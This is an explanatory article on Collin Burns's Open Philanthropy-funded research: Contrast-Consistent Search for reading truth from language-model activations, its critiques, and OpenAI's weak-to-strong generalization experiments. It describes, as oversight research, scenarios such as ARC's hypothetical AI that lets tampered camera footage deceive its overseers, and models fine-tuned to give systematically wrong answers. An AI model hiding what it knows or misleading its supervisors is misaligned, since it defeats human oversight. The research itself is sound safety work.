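# Open Philanthropy's 2021 AI Fellowship to Collin Burns and the research that followed

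## The 2021 fellowship and why Burns was chosen

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organization, ran the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which supported PhD students in artificial intelligence and machine learning for several years and let them choose their research. In April 2021 it awarded the fellowship to a class that included Collin Burns, who was about to start a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. As a fellow, Burns wrote a 2022 paper on finding out what a language model represents as true without giving it any correct answers. By 2023 he was at OpenAI, working on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

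### The funder and its terms

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but Good Ventures remained its main funder. Open Philanthropy's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes it as having worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". On November 18, 2025, it announced that it would continue with the same mission under the name Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, so a fellowship class costing about $1 million was a small part of its giving.

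UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice to graduate students at Santa Barbara, described the round in which Burns was chosen. Fellows would receive a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees every year from their selection until the end of the fifth year of the PhD. Full-time students in any country could apply, with any research topic within AI, by a deadline in October 2020. The amounts were the same a year later, when Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, invited applications for the next class. Bergal added that students who already had funding were welcome if the program's mission and community appealed to them.

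That invitation fits the program's stated aims. Open Philanthropy wanted to support a small group of researchers and build a community around them, and it planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could meet each other and other researchers with similar interests. It funded the program because it believed AI might eventually change civilization as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did, probably for the better but with significant risks. It gave fellows what it called a "broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable and then pursue it. The fellowship assigned no project, so Burns's later work can't be checked against a promised result.

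### The class of 2021

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page for 2021 names Daniel Dewey as the grant's investigator and puts the number of applicants at 397. The selectors looked for strong academic records, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, and for people who wanted to build their research around the large, long-run effects of AI. Besides Burns, the page profiles four people:

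- Jared Quincy Davis, at Stanford, studied what it would take to apply advances like those behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo to messier real-world problems.
- Jesse Mu, also at Stanford, worked on using language to make models easier to interpret and better at generalizing.
- Meena Jagadeesan, at Berkeley, worked on the theory of machine learning systems that have economic and social effects.
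- Tan Zhi-Xuan, at MIT, built models for inferring people's goals and values from how they behave.

Burns's short entry describes him as broadly interested in foundational work to make AI systems more trustworthy, aligned with human values and useful for human decisions, and particularly enthusiastic about using language to control and interpret machine learning models. Open Philanthropy did not publish its reasons for choosing individual fellows, so an account of why it picked Burns has to rest on the criteria, this entry and the papers he had written.

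Published figures for the total funding differ. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page gives about $1,300,000 over five years for five fellows. A 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's page gives about $1,000,000 over five years for four fellows, but then lists five. Open Philanthropy says the total is an estimate that it might update as tuition costs and exchange rates became clear, which could explain the different totals but probably not the different numbers of fellows. The lower figure may leave out one fellow's funding, since the $300,000 gap is a little more than one average share, but neither organization gives a reason.

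The average is $260,000 per fellow by Good Ventures' figures and $250,000 by Open Philanthropy's. (Dividing the lower total among all five people listed gives $200,000.) Neither organization has published Burns's share, but on paper it was probably larger than the average. As an incoming student, he was entitled to up to five years of support, and five years of stipend and research money come to $250,000 before tuition. He may not have drawn the full amount, since he was working at OpenAI by 2023.

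The 2019, 2020 and 2022 classes were larger than the 2021 class. According to Open Philanthropy's pages for those years, it chose eight fellows from more than 175 applicants in 2019, for about $2,325,000, and ten from more than 380 in 2020, for about $2,300,000. In 2022 it chose eleven for about $1,840,000, a much lower average per fellow, but it split the cost of five of them equally with another funder, the Future of Life Institute.

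### What the selectors could see

By the October 2020 deadline, Burns had at least three substantial papers to show. The earliest came from his undergraduate years at Columbia. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) presents a way to test which parts of an input a model relies on. The test replaces one part of the input, such as a region of a photograph, with plausible but uninformative substitutes, and checks whether the model's original output is unusual compared with its outputs for the substitutes. It then applies a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the parts it flags. In one photograph of two impalas, a popular existing method identified the animal on the left as the reason for the model's answer, but replacing that animal barely changed the model's confidence, while replacing the one on the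 right cut it sharply. Burns and his coauthors argued that a method for building trust in a model must itself be reliable, a standard that later researchers would apply to Burns's own work.

The other two papers introduced benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Burns shared first authorship of *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) with Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student at Berkeley. Its dataset, ETHICS, contains more than 130,000 examples that test whether a model can predict ordinary moral judgments, for instance that it is rude to press an elevator's close button as someone runs toward it. Burns was second author, after Hendrycks, of *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.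 The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its confidence was also a poor indicator of its accuracy, and the two differed by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects.

Two more papers appeared in March 2021, after the deadline but before the award, so the selectors may not have seen them. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school competitions, on which large language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. It estimated that, on existing trends, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. That forecast is now out of date. By April 2026, *MathNet* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% on olympiad problems. The other March paper, which Burns wrote with the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, concerned the internal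 numbers of image classifiers and is discussed below.

This record matches the criteria well. ETHICS addresses human values directly, the Columbia paper is about interpretation, and MMLU measures what models have learned from text. Burns was already doing this kind of research, with people close to the program, before the fellowship funded any of it. Steinhardt co-authored all three benchmark papers. He also advised Hendrycks, whom Open Philanthropy had made a fellow in 2020, and co-advised Jagadeesan, who joined in the same class as Burns. No published source shows whether these connections influenced the selectors.

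### Language models, activations and probes

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with an enormous body of text, including books, websites and encyclopedias, which software cuts into short pieces called tokens. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Repeating this throughout the text is called pretraining. Developers can then continue training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, which is called fine-tuning.

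Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. A model may therefore learn a lot of accurate information and still give a false answer when that is the more likely continuation. The MMLU results include a small example of the gap between what a model has learned and what it outputs. GPT-3 could expand the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Its MMLU accuracy also depended on the prompt. With the same parameters, it scored about 37.7% when the prompt contained no worked examples and 43.9% when it contained five.

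A researcher who distrusts a network's output can look at its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes layer by layer between input and output. Activations are different for every input, unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The second March paper, *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021), examined a technique that adjusts activations to help an image classifier cope with unfamiliar pictures. The technique takes a batch of new pictures, without their correct answers, and rescales the activations so that their average and spread match those from the training data. It raised accuracy from 38.1% to 46.9% on a test set of blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, but lowered it from 65.0% to 52.5% on small pictures whose edges the researchers had blacked out.

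One of their simple cases shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a single activation clusters around −2 for one class of picture and around +2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier decides by the sign. If the two classes are equally common, the overall average is 0. If the first class makes up seven eighths of the new pictures, the average falls to −1.5, although no individual picture looks any different. Shifting everything up by 1.5 to restore the old average moves the first cluster from −2 to −0.5, raising the classifier's error rate on that class from about 2% to about 31%. Without the correct answers, the technique cannot distinguish a change in the pictures from a change in the mix of classes. Methods that find structure in activations without labels always depend on an assumption of this kind, including the method Burns published in 2022.

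A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a language model's activations. Researchers normally train it using ground-truth labels, which are the correct answers attached to the examples. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs many statements through the model and records the list of activations h for each, along with whether the statement is true. The probe computes p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The weights w then define a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations carry information that tracks truth, at least for statements of that kind, but the model may not use this information when it produces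 an answer.

### Answers that people cannot check

Ordinary probes need labels, and so does the usual way of making a language model helpful and honest. In training from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted ratings. This optimizes for the raters' approval, which is a good stand-in for correctness as long as they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

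For the ETHICS dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues had several paid workers relabel each example and discarded the examples on which they disagreed. This is sensible for everyday moral questions, since ordinary people are competent judges of them and agreement is decent evidence that a label is right. The method would work less well for MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues report that paid workers without special training got 34.5% of its questions right, against an estimated 89.8% for experts. GPT-3 got 43.9%, which was already better than the kind of worker who might have been hired to rate its answers.

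If raters cannot judge an answer, they rate a wrong answer that sounds right as highly as a correct one. If most raters believe something false, they rate the correct answer lower, and training pushes the model away from it. Hiring more raters averages out random errors but not the mistakes they share. Hiring experts helps until the systems do work that the experts cannot evaluate either.

Open Philanthropy was already funding research on this problem before it chose Burns. According to its profile of Ethan Perez, a fellow in the 2020 class, supervised learning (training on labeled examples) cannot "even in principle" answer questions that people cannot. That may be too strong, because a model that already learned the right concept in pretraining might need only a rough indication of which task people want done, and could then become more accurate than its labels. Burns would test that possibility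 at OpenAI. In his 2022 paper, he tried a more radical approach, which was to look for the truth in a model's activations without any labels.

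## Finding what a language model knows without labels, 2021 to 2022, and later tests

The best-documented link between the fellowship and a particular piece of research is in the acknowledgements of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which state that an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship supported Burns. He shared first authorship with Haotian Ye of Peking University, and the other authors were Steinhardt and another Berkeley professor, Dan Klein. The four also thank Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, for suggesting experiments and for unspecified "resources early on in the project".

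### Eliciting latent knowledge

A year earlier, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) had described the problem that the paper takes up. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people rate best. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera, so that the footage looks just as good as if the diamond were safe. The AI must somehow have represented the tampering to predict that footage correctly, and the problem is to get this information out of it.

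The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reporter might learn to translate the AI's internal picture of events into human terms, as its designers want, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the video would conclude. If people judge every training case correctly, the two strategies give identical answers in training and differ only when something later fools people. If the training labels contain human mistakes, predicting the person's conclusion fits the labels better.

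ARC wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case. Its researchers played a game in which a "builder" proposed a method and a "breaker" could describe any consistent scenario, however unlikely, in which it would fail. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, every strategy they had thought of failed by this standard, although the situations in which the strategies failed "may or may not come up in practice".

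Burns thought much theoretical work on alignment was too focused on worst cases. Real neural networks often have convenient structure that nobody can guarantee in advance, and he wanted to exploit it. He was also dissatisfied with much of the experimental work. He expected training from human feedback to break down once people could no longer judge the answers, so its good results on current models were poor evidence about the future. A method that never uses human judgments avoids this weakness. Burns reasoned that if such a method works on questions people can check, that is at least some evidence that it will work on questions they can't. He thought debate between AI systems and other ways of assisting human supervisors had a reasonable chance of success, but that too many researchers were working on them and too few were starting from scratch.

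### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

The method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from yes-no questions without answers. The researcher writes each question once with each answer to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true. The researcher runs both through the language model, leaving its parameters unchanged, and records the activations at the last token.

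The two lists of activations differ partly simply because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, then does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe of the kind described above turns each adjusted list into a probability that the text is true, written p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

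An ordinary probe would now need labels to set its weights. CCS sets them by minimizing the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

- consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that assigns 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability toward zero. If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it assigns 0.5 to both, the losses are 0 and 0.25, for a higher total of 0.25.

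To answer a question after training, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, since both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". In the example, this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so CCS predicts "Yes".

Swapping the two probabilities in every pair leaves both losses unchanged, so the losses cannot distinguish a probe that gets every question right from one that gets every question wrong. Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell them apart without labels, provided the model can handle compound statements. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, "both are true" must be false and "at least one is true" must be true, so where the probe puts these compound statements shows which side means true. In their evaluations, they instead used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it means that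 no probe can score below 50%.

### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered product and movie reviews, news topics, logical implication, story endings and common sense. They took 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with equal numbers of each answer, and phrased them in about nine ways. They compared CCS with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly when asked directly. They used a "calibrated" version of this measure, moving the threshold so that the model gives each answer half the time. A probe trained with labels on the same activations served as a ceiling.

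| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

On average, CCS closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between the models' own answers and the labeled probe. Much of the gain came from T5, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than asking the model directly. These averages exclude the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, CCS scored 77.6%, compared with 90.5% for the model's own answers.

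The accuracy of CCS also varied less with question phrasing, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points instead of 6.1. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, so CCS was finding something more general than a feature specific to one task.

Burns's main aim was a method that would still work when a model's output was false, not one that beat zero-shot accuracy. He and his colleagues tried to create that situation by putting absurd questions and answers before the real question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then give more wrong answers, even if its activations still represent the right one. The zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

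This is weaker evidence than it first appears. The absurd text barely affected the other models, and GPT-J's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.2%, so only UnifiedQA provided a real test. Burns and colleagues noted in a footnote that adding text with correct answers had a similar effect, so the text may have confused UnifiedQA by being unusual rather than by prompting it to imitate falsehoods. The result also depended on which part of the network they probed. CCS stayed accurate on the encoder, which reads the input, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder, which produces the answer. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper (2023) urged researchers to be very cautious when discussing deception or hidden knowledge inside language models.

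### What does the work in CCS

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS with the idea that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, but their results suggest that this structure contributed little to CCS's accuracy. The "top principal component" method in the table takes the difference between the two lists of activations in each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and classifies each question by which side its difference falls on. This method has no explicit rule that probabilities must add up to 1, yet its mean accuracy is 98% of CCS's.

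This is not entirely a coincidence. Let u and v be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, each averaging zero after the subtraction step. The variance of u − v is the average of u², plus the average of v², minus twice the average of uv. The squared terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the variance when u and v have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Once a researcher has built good contrast pairs, a standard method that looks for large differences gets most of the benefit.

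Later work examined the two losses. Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced them with a different function that could produce almost the same probe and, with another setting, tentatively improved on its accuracy. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each loss in turn on five datasets where CCS worked well with Meta's Llama-2-7b. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency loss but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence loss. Other changes to the training, meant to stop the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, did not compensate for removing the confidence loss, and accuracy ranged from 58% to 77%.

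They explain this by the amount of variation in each direction. Along a direction where activations hardly vary, both texts in a pair score close to zero, so both probabilities are close to 0.5 and add up to about 1 simply because there is so little variation. The confidence loss steers the search toward directions with more variation, where opposite scores are informative. Schouten and Bloem therefore look for directions in which the sum of a pair's scores is small relative to the overall variation. This version has an exact solution, so it does not depend on random starting values, and it is about as accurate as CCS.

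A practical problem was that CCS's results on some datasets varied with its random starting values. In Schouten and Bloem's tests with 30 random starts, CCS averaged 99% or more on simple statements about cities and translations, but between 48% and 59% on COPA and RTE, two of the 2022 datasets. Where results varied between starts, their solution indicated that the contrast pairs had not isolated a single feature.

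In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) had already shown that chance was a misleading baseline. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because any accuracy below 50% was flipped, so that 40% counted as 60%. A reply from the CCS authors' side pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors. Roger also found that a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes, which supported one of the CCS authors' claims.

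Other results were harder to reconcile with a single truth direction. Roger ran CCS 20 times, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all the previous ones, and accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction from the activations lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. The reply was that the 2022 paper had never claimed a unique direction, and that all 20 might sort statements in roughly the same way. Rough agreement would be enough for answering ordinary questions, but it doesn't settle which direction to trust when they give different answers.

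Roger also measured the CCS loss on new questions, which the paper had not reported. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, and trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss. They often classified both texts in a pair as true, or both as false, and still got the answer right because they gave the correct one a higher probability. Their accuracy on those questions can't have come from following the rule that exactly one text in each pair is true.

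The subtraction step assumes that the two answers are correct about equally often. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that CCS can fail when one answer is correct much more often than the other. Burns and Steinhardt had found a similar problem in image classifiers. In a simple example, truth adds 1 to an activation and falsehood subtracts 1. With balanced answers, subtracting the averages leaves these values unchanged. If "Yes" is correct nine times out of ten, the "Yes" texts average 0.8 and the "No" texts −0.8. After subtraction, a typical question's two texts score 0.2 and −0.2 instead of 1 and −1, so a little noise can reverse the answer. All the datasets in the 2022 experiments were balanced, but balancing a dataset requires knowing its labels, so there would be no guarantee of balance in a set of questions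 that nobody can answer.

### Features other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss by tracking a consistent feature other than truth. For example, a probe could respond only to whether a question mentions an animal, assigning 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text if it does, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero, even though the probe answers "Yes" to "Are cats reptiles?" The same construction works for any way of dividing the questions into two groups.

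The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, therefore ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. On DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods at identifying positive reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

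This result is odd because the added word is the same in both texts of a contrast pair. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts the same probability and have a high consistency loss. To separate the two groups, the probe has to respond to a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Chinchilla's activations apparently contain such combinations in a form that a linear probe can detect.

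A more realistic experiment added a sentence about what someone called Alice thought of each review, and the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on company questions and correct answers on other questions, although the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate. Farquhar and colleagues caution that when the prompt states Alice's opinion, for instance, a probe might only be checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the proposed answer, without representing her beliefs.

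These experiments revive ARC's worry about a reporter that imitates a human, which Burns had anticipated. He expected a very capable model to represent only a few truth-like features, such as what a person would say and the model's own conclusions, so researchers could list them all and pick the right one. On questions that no person can answer, the feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give probabilities much closer to 0% or 100%. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Neither side could settle this with the models of the time, since there were no questions that a model was known to get right and that no person could answer. The experiments do show that consistency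 under negation is too weak a test to pick out the model's own view.

### Comparison with probes that use labels

A fairer test needs a model that has the right information but reliably outputs something else. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built 96 such models at the research group EleutherAI and the University of Washington. Open Philanthropy was one of their funders. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, a model prompted with Bob's name accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

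They trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. They scored each probe by how far it closed the gap between a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and one trained on correct answers. CCS closed 54% of the gap, and the best labeled probe, which also used contrast pairs, closed 75%. When they trained CCS on all the questions, including hard ones and Bob's, its score dropped to 15%. The inventors of CCS had intended it to be used this way, because a method without labels should be able to learn from questions that nobody can grade. Varied phrasing also hurt CCS, and on one model, Mistral 7B, mixing many prompt formats lowered its score from 67% to about zero.

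One advantage of CCS was that it rarely reproduced Bob's errors, and CCS probes that worked well on Alice's questions usually worked on Bob's too. Labeled probes were less predictable, and in the later layers of a network they sometimes matched the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a labeled method with the same advantage.

CCS is not a dependable way to find out what a model represents as true, and the 2025 work made it easier to understand but no more dependable. The 2022 paper showed that unlabeled activations can yield correct answers well above chance, which some researchers had not expected. Its contrast pairs have proved more useful than the loss function that gave the method its name. Anyone who has even a modest supply of trustworthy answers to easy questions should probably use them. By the time Mallen and colleagues published their results, Burns was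 at OpenAI, training strong models on labels that were partly wrong. He later returned to label-free methods at Anthropic.

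## OpenAI and weak-to-strong generalization, 2023 to 2024, and later results

Burns moved from Berkeley to OpenAI in 2023, although the month is unclear. He was in the second year of his doctorate when the CCS paper came out, and by December 2023 he was presenting OpenAI's research. He probably left without finishing the PhD, though no source settles the question. The speaker biographies for a talk at OpenAI, Burns and Izmailov's *Weak to Strong Generalization* (2024), state that Pavel Izmailov defended a doctorate in 2023, but only that Burns "was a PhD student at Berkeley". The host said that Burns "did his PhD" there, but Burns's website lists no degree.

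### The Superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date.

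The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. Training such a system would require feedback on work that people find hard to evaluate, so the team would study how AI could help people evaluate other AI, and how models extend what they learn from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise. Burns worked on the second problem, generalization.

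### An analogy for supervising a smarter system

The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), appeared that December, with Burns as the first of twelve authors. It addresses the same problem as CCS. Nobody had a superhuman system to experiment on, so the team substituted a large language model for it and a small one for the human supervisor.

It was not obvious what would happen. Training rewards the large model for matching the small one's labels, so it might simply learn to make the same mistakes. But if it had already learned the task in pretraining, it might outperform its labels. Each experiment has three training runs:

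1. **Weak supervisor.** Researchers fine-tune a small model on ground-truth labels, then use its predictions on new examples as "weak labels".
2. **Strong student.** They fine-tune a large model on the weak labels.
3. **Strong ceiling.** They fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels, to estimate the best it can do.

The main measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

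If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a PGR of 75%. PGR is zero if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it reaches the ceiling.

### Results on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. They describe sizes as fractions of GPT-4's training compute or by comparison with older models, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, not GPT-2 itself.

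The language tasks came from 22 datasets, including four parts of ETHICS. Burns and colleagues turned them into yes-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing would score 50%. Students scored higher than their supervisors in almost every pairing. PGR was above 20% even when the student was vastly larger than the supervisor, and often above 50% for the largest students. In one example from Burns and Izmailov, the GPT-2-level supervisor scored about 62% and GPT-4's ceiling was about 90%.

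For chess, the model had to produce the best move in a puzzle. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the pattern on language tasks.

The third task was reward modeling, a step in training from human feedback. The model had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred. This was the most practically important test and had the worst results. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that training from human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new techniques.

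### Letting the student disagree

With unlimited data and training, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes. Real students partly do this. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, sometimes before it had seen every example once. On language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but identifying that point requires the correct answers.

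Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

f is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", and w is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is smallest when the student's probability matches the target. The first term pulls the student toward the weak label. The second pulls it toward greater confidence in its own prediction, because f̂ is that prediction rounded to 1 or 0. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

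Suppose α is 0.75, the student's probability is 0.9 and the supervisor's is 0.4. The two terms together act like a single target of 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. That is close to the student's current probability, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would pull it toward 0.4. This helps if the student is right, but makes its mistake harder to correct if it is confidently wrong.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, as intended. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and Burns and Izmailov reported negative results on two or three of the 22 datasets. The loss did not help with reward modeling.

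It also shares a weakness with CCS. The cutoff for rounding moves during training so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits datasets with balanced answers. For other datasets, researchers would have to estimate the right proportion from the weak labels, which may be biased.

The other two methods helped where the confidence loss did not. In bootstrapping, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one still. In chess, Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, and accuracy kept improving with student size instead of leveling off. Chess suited this method because PGR was high when the gap between supervisor and student was small and low when it was large. Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modeling.

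For reward modeling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of conversations and responses, without telling it which responses people preferred. This generative fine-tuning was meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model before it saw any weak labels. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, which again requires knowing the correct answers, it brought PGR to about 30% to 40%. Some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, which would have given the student examples of good work that a weak supervisor could not provide.

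Burns and colleagues also tested how fine-tuning a model on weak labels affects linear probes of its activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with ground-truth labels on the original model's activations averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a new probe trained with ground-truth labels reached 78%. The weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even where the model's output was still wrong.

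They also tried training only on easy questions with correct answers, the kind of supervision that worked better than CCS in the later "quirky" model experiments. Large models often did well on language tasks this way. But in chess, models trained on easy puzzles were no better at the hardest ones than models with no fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Two differences from the real problem

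Burns and colleagues identified two main ways their experiments might be too easy. The first is that a future system will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because it will have learned from so much human writing. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small language models. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. Human errors might be much easier for a superhuman model to copy, which is ARC's worry about a reporter that imitates a person.

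To test an extreme case, they added a sentence to every question stating the weak supervisor's answer, which made it trivially easy to copy. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. This is the most worrying result in the paper because, although nobody would deliberately give the student the supervisor's answer, a model that can work out what people believe has much the same information.

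The pattern of a supervisor's errors matters as well as their number. In another test, students easily beat supervisors whose errors were random, but barely improved on equally accurate supervisors whose errors they could reproduce. People's shared misconceptions are more like the errors that students could reproduce.

The other difference is in pretraining. GPT-4's training text included games by fairly strong chess players and probably simple science questions like those in one of the datasets. The weak labels may only have needed to bring out answers that people had already supplied. No such text exists for knowledge that people don't have.

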